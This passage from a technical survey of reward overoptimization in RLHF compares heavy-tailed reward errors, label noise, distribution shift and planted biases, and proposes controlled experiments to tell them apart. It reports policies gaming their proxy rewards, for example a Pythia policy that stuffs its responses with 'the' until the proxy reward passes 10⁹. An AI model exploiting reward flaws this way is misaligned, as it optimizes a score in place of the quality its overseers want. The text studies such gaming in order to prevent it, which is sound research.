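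Gui and colleagues ran a larger and better controlled set of simulations, with 162 settings that combined three distributions of V (uniform, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and normal), six correlations between U and V from 0.5 to 0.95, and nine kinds of error. In every setting they rescaled the noise to reach the target correlation, so that proxies with the same correlation differed only in the kind of error. They drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates per setting and counted a decline only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop between the peak and N = 512 was entirely above zero.

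With a uniform V, 24 of the 54 settings produced a decline. These were exactly the settings whose errors were t-distributed with six or fewer degrees of freedom. Normal and Laplace errors never produced a decline, as the theory requires.

| Degrees of freedom of the t errors | Settings that declined by N = 512 | N^(−1/ν) at N = 512 | Approximate peak when the noise is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6 of 6 | 0.08 | 9 |
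| 3 | 6 of 6 | 0.13 | 11 |
| 4 | 6 of 6 | 0.21 | 17 |
| 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.35 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 of 6 | 0.54 | 200 |
| 30 | 0 of 6 | 0.81 | 330,000 |

The last two columns explain why errors with 30 degrees of freedom showed no decline, although in theory they bring V back to the base average just as surely as the others. A t-distributed error with ν degrees of freedom exceeds a high level s with probability proportional to s^(−ν), so the winner of N draws has a score of order N^(1/ν). At a score of s, the log-density of the error falls by about (ν + 1)/s per unit, which is how much an extra unit of true reward improves the odds of reaching that score. This gives

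E[V | U = s] − μ ≈ (ν + 1) · Var(V)/s,

where μ is the base average. Substituting the winner's score, the advantage over random selection shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν). With 2.5 degrees of freedom, this factor is already down to 0.08 at 512 draws. With 30 degrees of freedom, it would take 512¹², or about 3 × 10³², draws to get there. (The formula describes the decline after the peak, so 0.81 is only a rough guide for a curve that is still rising.)

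The peak column comes from a rule of thumb in the same paper. The log-density of a t error gets steeper until the error reaches √ν times its scale, then flattens. The decline should therefore start when N is large enough for samples to include errors of that size, at about N = 1/P(T > √ν). With ten degrees of freedom, the predicted peak is inside the tested range, but the drop by N = 512 was too small to establish. Errors with about four degrees of freedom or fewer are therefore better suited to experiments meant to show the effect of a heavy tail.

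A more accurate proxy delayed the decline and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 draws to 32 and cut the drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of V. With six degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at 128 draws and the drop was only 0.018, with an interval of 0.012 to 0.024. With 500 sets of candidates instead of 20,000, that interval would be about six times as wide and would include zero, so an experiment on a few hundred prompts can easily miss a decline this small.

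The distribution of V matters too. With V equal to 0 or 1, 28 of 54 settings showed a decline. With a normal V, only 17 did, because V then has no upper limit and better responses keep appearing as the sample grows. This fits the later peaks that Kwa and colleagues saw with an unbounded V. Errors proportional to V never produced a clear decline, even though their spread depends on quality. When V is uniform or normal, this noise is largest at both extremes of V, and among equally noisy responses, a high score is still more likely to come from a good one.

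In 12 further settings, Gui and colleagues used normal errors whose spread changed steadily with V, by a factor of about 7.4 between the worst responses and the best. When the best responses had the noisiest scores, V was still at its highest at N = 512 in all six settings. When the worst responses had the noisiest scores, the four declines mentioned earlier occurred at correlations of 0.5 to 0.8, after peaks at 4, 6, 12 and 32 draws. At a correlation of 0.5, V ended up below random selection. At 0.8, V still fell by 0.6, even though the proxy ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, which is respectable for a reward model. In any planted-noise experiment, a decline under normal noise may therefore just mean that the experimenter let the spread vary with V.

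### Heavy-tailed rewards in training runs

Kwa and colleagues also added a heavy-tailed error to the reward while training Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with PPO. A reward model built from the same network served as V, and the proxy was V plus this error, which depended on how often the word "the" occurred in the response. They limited responses to 256 tokens, left rewards unclipped and automatically adjusted the KL penalty toward a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later, its responses contained a very high number of them, and the proxy reward passed 10⁹.

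This result shows that PPO can find and exploit a heavy-tailed error, which the existence theorems leave open. It is weaker evidence that the heavy tail caused the overoptimization. The error depended on a word count, which a policy can raise gradually. Responses with slightly more "the"s scored slightly better, so every update had a direction to follow, as it would with a bias. Since a response had at most 256 tokens, the error must also have grown steeply with the count (256⁴ is about 4 billion). Kwa and colleagues did not test a light-tailed bonus, such as one point per "the", which might have ruined the text just as thoroughly.

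It is also unclear whether the run showed the failure that the theorems describe, in which the policy stays close to the base policy and only rarely exploits the error. Suppose a response full of "the"s is so improbable that producing it every time would mean a divergence of 500 nats from the base policy. If the target of 0.5 nats applied to whole responses, the policy could produce such a response only about once in 1,000 attempts. In that case, either the published sample was rare or the adaptive penalty had failed to keep the divergence near its target. The paper reports the size of the proxy reward and two sample texts, but no curve for V or the divergence. Kwa and colleagues claim only that the basic pattern can occur and say that it depends on the training settings.

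An experiment in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* comes closer to pure noise. It added random errors from a Weibull distribution, shifted to have mean zero, to the scores of a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these noisy scores and used a stronger reward model's scores to track V. In every run, V rose and then leveled off, even with the heaviest tails.

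At first sight this counts against the heavy-tail explanation, but the design has several problems:

- All the reported noise runs used Rényi penalties, which punish large increases in the probability of individual responses more than KL does. There was no run with an ordinary KL penalty and none with light-tailed noise, so the experiment cannot show what either change does.
- The noise kept the average score of each response unchanged. If the experimenters drew it afresh at each scoring, as the formula suggests, it gave the policy nothing to exploit.
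- They did not match the variance. They varied the Weibull shape from 0.5 to 0.2 at a fixed scale, which raises the standard deviation from 4.5 to about 1,900 times that scale. Any difference between these runs could reflect the amount of noise as well as its tail.

The training algorithm may also have hidden the tail. The experiment used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them. The original form of GRPO, as described in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of G responses has a far larger reward than the rest, its standardized value approaches √(G − 1), no matter how large the reward is. With the experiment's four responses per prompt, the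 limit is 1.7. An outlier can still make the differences among the other three responses negligible, but it cannot produce an update a million times too large.

### Random rewards in reasoning models

Most experiments on random reward noise from 2025 and 2026 concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and returns 1 or 0. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), the experimenters turned a 0 into a 1 with probability ρ⁺ and a 1 into a 0 with probability ρ⁻, independently for each response. They tried five pairs of rates on small Qwen and Llama models. The average reward of a response is then

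ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · V,

which still increases with V as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. Such flips weaken the signal without changing which policy is best. And a reward that is always 0 or 1 has no tail, so these experiments cannot test the heavy-tail explanation.

Experimenters can easily mistake what kind of noise a dataset contains. Earlier work reported that models trained on entirely incorrect answers still improved by up to 24% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and several researchers concluded that this kind of training tolerates noise well. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes that result mainly to correct answers left in the supposedly incorrect dataset. It also notes that the usual corrections for noise assume independent errors with known rates. A wrong answer key violates independence because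 it rewards the same wrong answer every time. A policy can learn to give that answer, so in that respect the error resembles a bias more than random noise.

Some experiments removed V altogether. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute over whether random rewards can improve a model. Some researchers found large gains for Qwen's mathematics models on MATH-500, while others found no consistent gain and sometimes a loss. One proposed explanation for the gains is that the models had memorized test problems. Another is a side effect of clipping, the rule in PPO and GRPO that limits how much a single update can change the policy's probabilities.

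*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on random rewards with the same clipping limit in both directions made the policy's outputs less varied in three model families. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B had different results after training on identical responses with identical random rewards.

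So noise that is unrelated to quality can still move a policy, and the direction depends on the model and the algorithm. An experiment that adds noise to V therefore needs a control run with the noise alone. Without that control, the experimenter could mistake a side effect of clipping for exploitation of the error.

### Flipped labels are a different kind of noise

Older work put the noise into the preference labels instead. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and swapped the winner and the loser in 25% of the comparisons before training the proxies. They chose this rate because human annotators often disagree on a quarter or more of pairs. With clean labels, they found overoptimization under best-of-N hard to observe even with up to 12,500 draws, so they used the flipped labels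 to make it easier to see.

This may look like evidence that random noise causes overoptimization, but flipped labels do not add a random error to each score. If a response would win a comparison with probability p, flipping a fraction ε of the labels changes that probability to

ε + (1 − 2ε) · p.

For any ε below one half, the better response still wins more than half the time. A flexible enough reward model trained on unlimited data would therefore rank the responses in the same order, and best-of-N uses only the ranking.

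Flipped labels do cause harm when data is limited. For two responses of similar quality, a noisy comparison carries only (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean one, which is a quarter when ε = 0.25. At that noise level, the 46,000 comparisons in the main experiments carried about as much information as 11,500 clean ones. Label noise therefore acts much like a smaller training set, which Gao and colleagues found makes overoptimization worse.

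The resulting errors are part of what the network learned, so similar responses probably share them. They also depend on randomness in training. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. With clean labels, the model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-N, while others with lower losses did. With flipped labels, selecting responses by the lowest of their five scores removed overoptimization, but selecting by the average did not. Since all five models had seen the same wrong labels, the harmful errors probably came from how each network generalized from its training examples. Such errors could have heavy or light tails, so the experiment does not test the heavy-tail explanation.

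### A design that separates the tail from the feature

To find out what went wrong in the PPO run of Kwa and colleagues, an experimenter could vary the tail of the error and its source separately, which no one appears to have done. The error would be either normal or t-distributed with three degrees of freedom. It would depend either on a count the policy can learn to raise, such as the number of "the"s, or on a hash of the response, which is a number computed from its exact text. With the hash, the same response always receives the same error, but no feature of the text predicts that error because changing a single word changes the hash completely.

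Both sources first produce a number z that is roughly standard normal under the base policy. For the count, z is the number of standard deviations above the average (after a transformation, if the counts are skewed). For the hash, the experimenter computes a number h between 0 and 1 from the prompt, the response and a secret key, and takes the normal quantile z = Φ⁻¹(h). The error is then

- normal: X = s · z
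- t-distributed: X = s · T(z), where T(z) is the value at the same quantile of a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to unit variance.

The constant s sets the size of the noise. The two shapes barely differ for ordinary responses, since T(2) is 1.9. They differ substantially only in the far tail, where T(5) is about 90 and T(10) is about 30 million. Under the base policy, the largest of a million errors would be around 5s for normal noise and around 60s for t noise.

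V could be the score of a gold reward model. The experimenter should check that neither the average nor the spread of V changes with z on base-policy responses. Otherwise, using the count would introduce a dependence between V and z that the hash avoids.

Noise distributions with equal variance can give the proxy different accuracy, so matching them takes care. If V and X are both normal with standard deviation 1, the proxy ranks 75% of pairs correctly. With t errors of the same variance, it ranks about 79% correctly, because most of the variance comes from a few extreme errors and the typical error is smaller. To bring accuracy down to 75%, the standard deviation of the t errors has to rise by about a third. The simplest solution is to run the t conditions at both standard deviations. If V declines at both, neither a larger variance nor a lower accuracy can be the reason. The sample variance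 of such heavy-tailed errors is unreliable, so s should come from the formula for the distribution.

The table shows the expected result of each combination. "RL" means PPO with a KL penalty of weight λ and without standardized or clipped rewards, so that the tail of the noise can affect the policy.

| Error | Best-of-N from the base policy | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, from the hash | V keeps rising | V rises, more slowly than without noise |
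| t, from the hash | V peaks early, then sinks toward the base average | V rises unevenly, and falls if the policy starts repeating lucky responses word for word |
| Normal, from the count | V keeps rising, unless responses with extreme counts are bad | The count rises by about s/λ standard deviations and stops, and V falls only if that many "the"s spoil the text |
| t, from the count | V peaks early and can end below the base average if responses with extreme counts are bad | The count runs away once training reaches the steep part of the curve, and V collapses |

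Best-of-N should be sensitive to the shape of the error but hardly to its source. The base policy does not change, so within a fixed pool of responses, a count unrelated to V acts like a random number. RL should be far more sensitive to the source. An update that favors a response with a large positive error also favors similar responses, but with hash-based noise their errors are unrelated to the first one, so the policy can gain from the noise only by reproducing the exact text. That is unlikely for long and varied answers, but it becomes more likely as outputs lose variety, which random rewards can themselves cause. A further run with fresh noise at every scoring would isolate this effect, since it removes the reward for repetition and changes nothing else.

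If V collapses under RL with t errors from the hash, heavy tails are enough to make a KL penalty fail in practice. If V collapses only when the error comes from the count, the explanation depends on which error shapes produce the collapse. A collapse under both shapes would mean that a learnable feature causes it and the heavy tail only speeds it up. A collapse under t errors alone would mean that it requires both a learnable feature and a heavy tail.

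The count result is probably more informative about real reward models than the hash result. A reward model computes its score from features of the text, so it is likely to make similar errors on similar responses. If those errors have heavy tails, a policy may well be able to approach the extreme values step by step, as the Pythia policy did.

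## Keeping the reward model's training data on-policy

If overoptimization happens because the reward model's training data no longer resemble what the policy writes, updating the data should prevent it. Experimenters have either collected new comparisons between the current policy's responses or reweighted the old comparisons toward the current policy. Both methods usually produce a better final policy. But most of these experiments also changed the amount of data, the KL penalty or the optimizer, so it takes some work to determine how much of the gain came from updating the data.

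### Four rounds of new comparisons

Wolf and colleagues tested fresh labels on AlpacaFarm, a set of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. The gold reward model that provided the labels had 7 billion parameters, the Pythia policy had 410 million, and most of the proxies had 70 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model marked the better one, and the team trained a new proxy from the same starting checkpoint. PPO then ran for 6,000 steps against that proxy. The penalty weight was only 0.0001, so moving 200 nats from the base policy reduced the reward by 0.02 points. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds in most conditions, and scored responses to 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps.

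In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. (For comparison, best-of-60,000 reaches 10 nats.) By the fourth round, no average curve collapsed this way if the team had restarted the policy from the base policy in each round. Most methods improved little after the third round, and a small gap between the proxy and gold scores remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of building the training set for a new proxy:

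- **Concatenate:** use every comparison collected so far, which makes 4,000 in the fourth round.
- **Take last:** use only the newest 1,000.
- **Sample:** draw a set of constant size evenly from all rounds.

Concatenation gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But it also quadrupled the data. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 might have helped a great deal even if every response had come from the base policy. (Their models and data were different, so the threshold may not carry over exactly.)

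"Take last" is the cleaner test of whether fresh data helps. The first-round proxy learned from 1,000 comparisons of base-policy responses, and the fourth-round proxy from 1,000 comparisons of responses by a recently optimized policy. The instructions, labeler and starting checkpoints were the same, but the collapse disappeared with the fourth-round proxy. If independent random errors had caused the collapse, retraining on the same number of comparisons should have produced similar errors and left the curve roughly unchanged. This is the study's best evidence for distribution shift, although it rests on four seeds instead of eight and on very small training sets.

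The "sample" condition did slightly better than "take last", even though only a quarter of its data came from the newest policy. One likely reason is that the policy restarts from the base policy in every round, so the proxy has to be accurate along the whole path of training. The newest comparisons only cover the region where the previous run ended.

### Measuring the distance between proxy and gold scores

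Average scores can hide disagreements about the highest-scoring responses, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. They standardized both to mean zero and variance one and then estimated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)].

Here u and u′ are the proxy rewards of randomly chosen responses, v and v′ are gold scores, and k(a, b) is a similarity that equals 1 when a = b and falls toward 0 as a and b move apart. The MMD is zero when the two distributions match.

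In every round, the MMD rose again after the policy moved past the kinds of responses in the proxy's training set, and it rose fastest in the first round. This fits distribution shift well, whereas a fixed bias or a heavy tail gives no particular reason for the mismatch to be smallest near the training data.

However, the MMD does not depend on which scores belong to which response. If the gold scores are symmetric around their mean and the proxy reverses their signs, the MMD is zero even though the proxy ranks every pair wrongly. The MMD also detects rare errors poorly because k never exceeds 1, so a single extreme score among 2,000 matters only if it is large enough to distort the standardization. In the fourth round, the "take last" runs had a consistently low MMD but lower gold scores than the concatenated runs, so a good match between distributions did not guarantee a better policy.

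In the same experiments, averaging the scores of the proxies from all four rounds did not clearly beat using the newest proxy alone. Averaging four independent errors halves their standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that overoptimization was not caused by errors that vary randomly from one reward model to the next, though three of the four proxies had been trained on older responses, which could have cancelled the benefit of averaging.

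Fresh data also did not restore policies that had already deteriorated. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting from the base policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, while matching runs that restarted kept improving. They attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, since training cannot reinforce a good answer that the policy never samples, even with a perfect reward model.

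### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues tried the same fix without new responses or labels, using the reweighting from their toy problem. They trained a language model on 100,000 sampled responses, then retrained the reward model on the original comparisons, weighted by the probability ratio between the current and base policies. They repeated this for two or three stages.

At the start of each stage, the team also reset PPO's optimizer and its value network, which predicts the reward a response will receive. The KL penalty then measured distance from the latest policy instead of the base policy.

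The main task was to summarize Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled 278,496 pairs of responses from the base policy and later judged how often the trained policy's summary beat a reference summary. A second task used short instructions from AlpacaFarm.

| Policy and task | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
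| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, instructions | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instructions | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points, and the other rows use one seed each. For summaries, the standard PPO runs and the three-stage runs used the same number of sampled responses, so longer training does not explain the gain. In a single five-stage run, Pythia 1B reached 74.9%, barely above the 74.4% it had after four stages.

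Standard PPO's performance mostly leveled off in these experiments instead of clearly getting worse, so the results are better evidence that the method raises maximum performance than that it prevents a decline.

### How much can the weights correct?

Ackermann and colleagues tested the accompanying changes separately on the Pythia 1B summarization task, with one seed. Standard PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Resetting the value network and optimizer brought that to 60.0%, and moving the KL reference brought it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. So about two-thirds of the total gain (7.9 of 12.1 points) was possible without changing the reward model.

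The theory of the KL penalty suggests why moving the reference has such a large effect. If training reached the optimum in each stage, the next policy would be proportional to the previous one times e^(U/λ). Three stages with the same proxy would give

π₃ ∝ π₀ · e^(3U/λ),

which is the optimal policy for a penalty one-third as strong. Ackermann and colleagues recognized that they were effectively loosening the penalty, and they tried weaker penalties in ordinary PPO. This helped but did not match the full method. PPO does not reach the optimum in practice, so the two procedures can still end in different places.

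The run with the moved reference kept the original reward model and let the policy move further from that model's training data. If distribution shift had already pushed the baseline past its peak, this should have lowered the true reward. Instead, the win rate rose by almost 8 points, so the original reward model was evidently still useful well beyond the point where standard PPO had stopped.

Retraining the reward model therefore accounts for at most 4.2 points, and the importance weights probably did not produce even those. Exact weights would be unusable here because a handful of pairs would dominate the training. If the log-ratios of two pairs differ by 100, one pair counts e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³ times as much as the other. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the ratio to the power η = 0.001, which turns a log-ratio of 100 into a weight of e^0.1 ≈ 1.1.

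In the main runs, they also replaced the base policy's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% base policy and 10% current policy:

w = [P₁ / (0.9 P₀ + 0.1 P₁)]^0.001,

where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of the pair under the base policy and the current policy. The ratio in brackets can never exceed 10, so no weight can exceed 10^0.001 ≈ 1.002. Pairs that have become less likely can still lose weight, but slowly: a log-ratio of −100 gives about 0.90. A reward model trained with weights like these sees almost the original dataset.

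The paper's appendix justifies the exponent as giving roughly the geometric mean of the per-token probability ratios. In the instruction task, a response has 106 tokens and a pair has 212, so the geometric mean would need an exponent of 1/212 ≈ 0.0047, about five times the one the paper uses.

The appendix also reports what happened with larger exponents, again with one seed and two stages:

| Exponent η | Weight for a log-ratio of 100, without the mixture | Win rate |
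|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |
| Standard PPO | (no reweighting) | 64.4% |

All four settings beat PPO, but a stronger correction did not help more. Adding the mixture at η = 0.001 gave a win rate of 74.4%, practically the same as without it. If correcting the shift had caused the gain, the win rate would probably have improved somewhat as the weights moved away from 1, at least until a few pairs began to dominate.

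Ackermann and colleagues got worse results when they retrained the reward model after every 25,000 or 50,000 responses than after every 100,000, even though more frequent retraining should help by keeping the reward model closer to the current policy. They suspect the cause is the value network, which is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 responses after a reset. That explanation is plausible, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a more up-to-date reward model helps.

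The experiments lack an obvious control, η = 0, which gives every pair weight 1 and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. Even that run might beat PPO with a moved reference, because a newly trained reward model probably makes somewhat different mistakes from the old one, as the differently seeded models of Coste and colleagues did. A policy that switches between reward models can exploit each one's mistakes for only part of its training. If η = 0 performed as well as the published method, the benefit would come from changing the random errors rather than from correcting distribution shift.

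### Fresh responses without fresh labels

Some recent methods update the reward model throughout training without anyone judging the new responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* keeps most of the reward model frozen and adjusts its final layers after every policy update. These layers also receive the policy's hidden states, the internal activations it computes while processing a response. For each prompt, the method treats the response that the reward model scores highest as the winner and the one it scores lowest as the loser, so the reward model supplies its own labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) takes a related approach, updating the reward model at each step on groups of responses from the current policy.

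Such labels can only make the reward model more confident, even when it has ranked two responses the wrong way round. On the Reddit task, updating the scoring layer with the reward model's own labels and no hidden states cut the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, while including the hidden states raised it to 81.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy rose from 28.4% to 34.5% with the hidden states, but fell to 25.4% when random noise replaced them.

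The hidden states matter, but this could be because they track the policy's drift, as the paper argues, or just because they are a good extra description of the text. An experimenter could test this by processing the same responses with the frozen base policy and using its hidden states instead, since these describe the text but contain nothing about the current policy. The published accuracy figures can't be used to separate the two explanations, because the rise from 72.3% to 78.6% was measured on a fixed test set and not on the current policy's responses.

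Responses from the current policy are of limited use without a reliable way to judge them. Ackermann and colleagues tested a baseline that has the current policy write ten responses to a prompt and treats one from the largest group of agreeing responses as better than one from outside that group. On Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B averaged 57.1% with this method, below standard PPO, and varied by almost 10 points between seeds.

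### Equal numbers of labels from the old and new policies

Early work with human labelers suggested that fresh labels help on some tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), 71% of the time labelers preferred summaries from a policy trained with continuing data collection to those from a policy trained only on the original model's responses. For tasks that only required a certain style, the two approaches worked about equally well.

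*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) controlled for the amount of data by comparing two policies whose reward models were each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first reward model used only the base dataset, while the second used equal parts base data, best-of-N data and data from policies already trained by RLHF. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, so it is unlikely that fresh data helped only by adding more comparisons. However, the experiment only measured which policy was better overall and didn't test whether either one got worse under further optimization.

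Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran the largest comparison at equal label counts in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, training a policy with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 simulated human choices. In the offline condition, every response came from the base policy. In the periodic condition, they collected 25,600 choices at a time between responses from the latest policy, then retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the choices so far. With the same number of choices, the periodic policy beat the base policy far more often than the offline policy did.

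This supports using fresh data, with two reservations. The team tuned each method separately by trial and error. For the offline runs, they also kept whichever checkpoint had the highest win rate on a set of test prompts, which removes any later decline from the results. The comparison therefore shows that fresh labels raise peak performance, but not whether they prevent the decline that follows.

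A direct test would follow the whole curve:

1. Train a proxy on 10,000 comparisons from the base policy, and optimize against it until the gold score has clearly fallen.
2. Collect 10,000 new comparisons on the same prompts. In one arm both responses come from the base policy, and in the other both come from the policy whose score has fallen.
3. In each arm, retrain the proxy from the same checkpoint on all 20,000 comparisons. Restart the policy from the base policy with an unchanged penalty and number of steps, and record the gold score throughout.

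Two further arms would be worth the cost. One retrains on the original 10,000 comparisons with a new random seed, to show what retraining does by itself. The other pairs a response from the current policy with one from the base policy. This matters because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences. Suppose the optimized policy ends every answer with the same stock phrase, and the proxy gives that phrase a bonus b. Between two such answers the bonus cancels:

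(U₁ + b) − (U₂ + b) = U₁ − U₂.

Adding more of these comparisons cannot lower b, because b can fall only when an answer with the phrase is compared with one without it. Wolf and colleagues drew both responses in each pair from the same policy, so their new labels may not have revealed errors shared by all of that policy's answers.

| New comparisons | Too little data | Distribution shift | Independent heavy-tailed errors |
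|---|---|---|---|
| None, new seed | Little change | Little change | Little change on average |
| Both responses from the base policy | Decline shrinks | Little change | Little change |
| Both from the current policy | Decline shrinks | Decline shrinks, except for errors common to all responses | Little change |
| One from each | Decline shrinks | Decline shrinks, including for common errors | Little change |

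Win rates varied between seeds by about 2.5 points in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. With that much variation, detecting a 4-point difference between two arms takes six or seven seeds per arm, but several of the ablations above used only one seed.

### When the decline survives fresh data

In simulations, the gold model defines the true reward, so each new batch of its labels moves the proxy closer to that reward. Human labelers who overrate long or flattering answers would repeat that bias in each round. The policy also affects which answers they judge, because developers build the preference dataset from the model's own outputs (*Alignment Tampering*, 2026). Simulations with a gold labeler therefore probably overstate how much new labels help in practice.

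Replacing the gold model with a language model does not solve this if the same model also does the grading. When Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano in both roles, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% over three stages, but that measure would count any stylistic bias in GPT-4.1 nano as quality.

A decline that remains after retraining could come from heavy-tailed errors or from several other causes. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, the policy moved hundreds of nats within a single round without any new labels, so the data were fresh for only part of each run. Their proxies were also a hundredth the size of the gold model. Proxies with 160 million parameters did consistently better than those with 70 million, which suggests that limited capacity was part of the problem.

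Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, found that true reward can decline even when the reward model's data is continually refreshed and its labels are exact. In their simulation, the policy chooses a point in ten dimensions, and the true reward has a single smooth peak. After each policy update, the reward model, a small neural network, is trained on the 50 most recent points and their true rewards. The policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. This drift was more likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward. Recent points cover only a small region, so such a network can fit them well and still be wrong about where the policy should go next.

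Their explanation is that the policy influences the next reward model through the data it produces, and ordinary training ignores this influence. They correct for it by adding a term to each response's score. In the simplest version it is proportional to

−X · ‖∇U‖²,

where X is the error U − V and ∇U is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. Overrated responses lose the most where the reward model is easiest to change.

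In a further test on a Llama policy with 1 billion parameters, a version that used the labeler's true preferences to compute X beat standard training by 440 wins to 256 on 817 questions. That margin is not surprising, because this version has information during selection that standard training lacks. The practical version, which estimates the error from the reward model's latest changes, has so far shown a modest benefit over standard training, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

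The optimizer can cause a decline too. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms "tank" after some number of batches, although new labels arrive after every 64 prompts. The policy update in their experiments uses p − ½ as its reward signal, where p is the proxy's estimate of the probability that a response beats another one. They prevented the fall by adding a small constant ε:

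p − ½ + ε.

For responses drawn at random from the policy, adding a constant leaves the expected update unchanged, because the average gradient of log π over the policy's own samples is zero. The cancellation is not exact in their algorithm, which also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses. The constant doesn't make the reward model more accurate. Without the constant, the signal always lies between −½ and ½, so a single extreme score could not have produced an extreme update. If adding the constant eliminates a decline, stale data or a heavy tail is therefore unlikely to have caused it.

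## Planting and removing a known bias

Fresh comparisons cannot remove a bias that the labelers share, so experimenters test for bias by changing how strongly the reward depends on one specific feature while keeping everything else the same. Some remove a bias from an existing reward model and check whether the decline in true reward disappears. Others plant a bias of known strength in a reward they trust, then check whether a decline appears and whether their methods correctly attribute the decline to that bias.

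Removal experiments use real reward models, but nobody knows how many other biases those models have. When researchers plant a bias, they know what there is to find, so they can also test the detection method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes such a test outside reward modeling. Researchers planted race, gender or age biases in language models and scored an AI agent on identifying them. The agent found race bias most easily and age bias least easily. Tools for inspecting the models' internals helped it identify race bias but made it worse at identifying age bias. A method that detects one planted bias may therefore miss another.

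### Early attempts to remove length

Most removal experiments concern length. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues balanced the training comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, collects the results. On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which erased about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Either the model had learned little besides length, or balancing also removed real information that length carried. In a later replication on the same data, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. On a second dataset, balancing barely changed the correlation, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons against ordinary PPO. On a third, the correlation vanished and the policy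 won 57%.

ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one to correlate with length and the other not to, and the policy then optimizes only the second. This removed nearly all the length correlation with little loss of accuracy, and ODIN policies scored higher than ordinary policies at equal length. Two later replications found no advantage, but one compared answers of different lengths, and training may not have worked properly in the other.

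### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues looked at what else changes when a policy can no longer profit from length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, on general instructions. From each score they subtracted a penalty:

U(x, y) − w · (tokens in y)/100.

They ran four seeds at each of three strengths (w = 0, 4 and 8) for 600 steps, then tested the policies on abilities largely unrelated to length.

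| | Base policy | w = 0 | w = 4 | w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on free-form trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence in trivia answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

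The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At w = 8 it also lowered free-form accuracy by 15 points, while stated confidence rose and became less predictive of correctness. None of these changes occurred without the penalty, so ordinary training against the reward model did not cause them.

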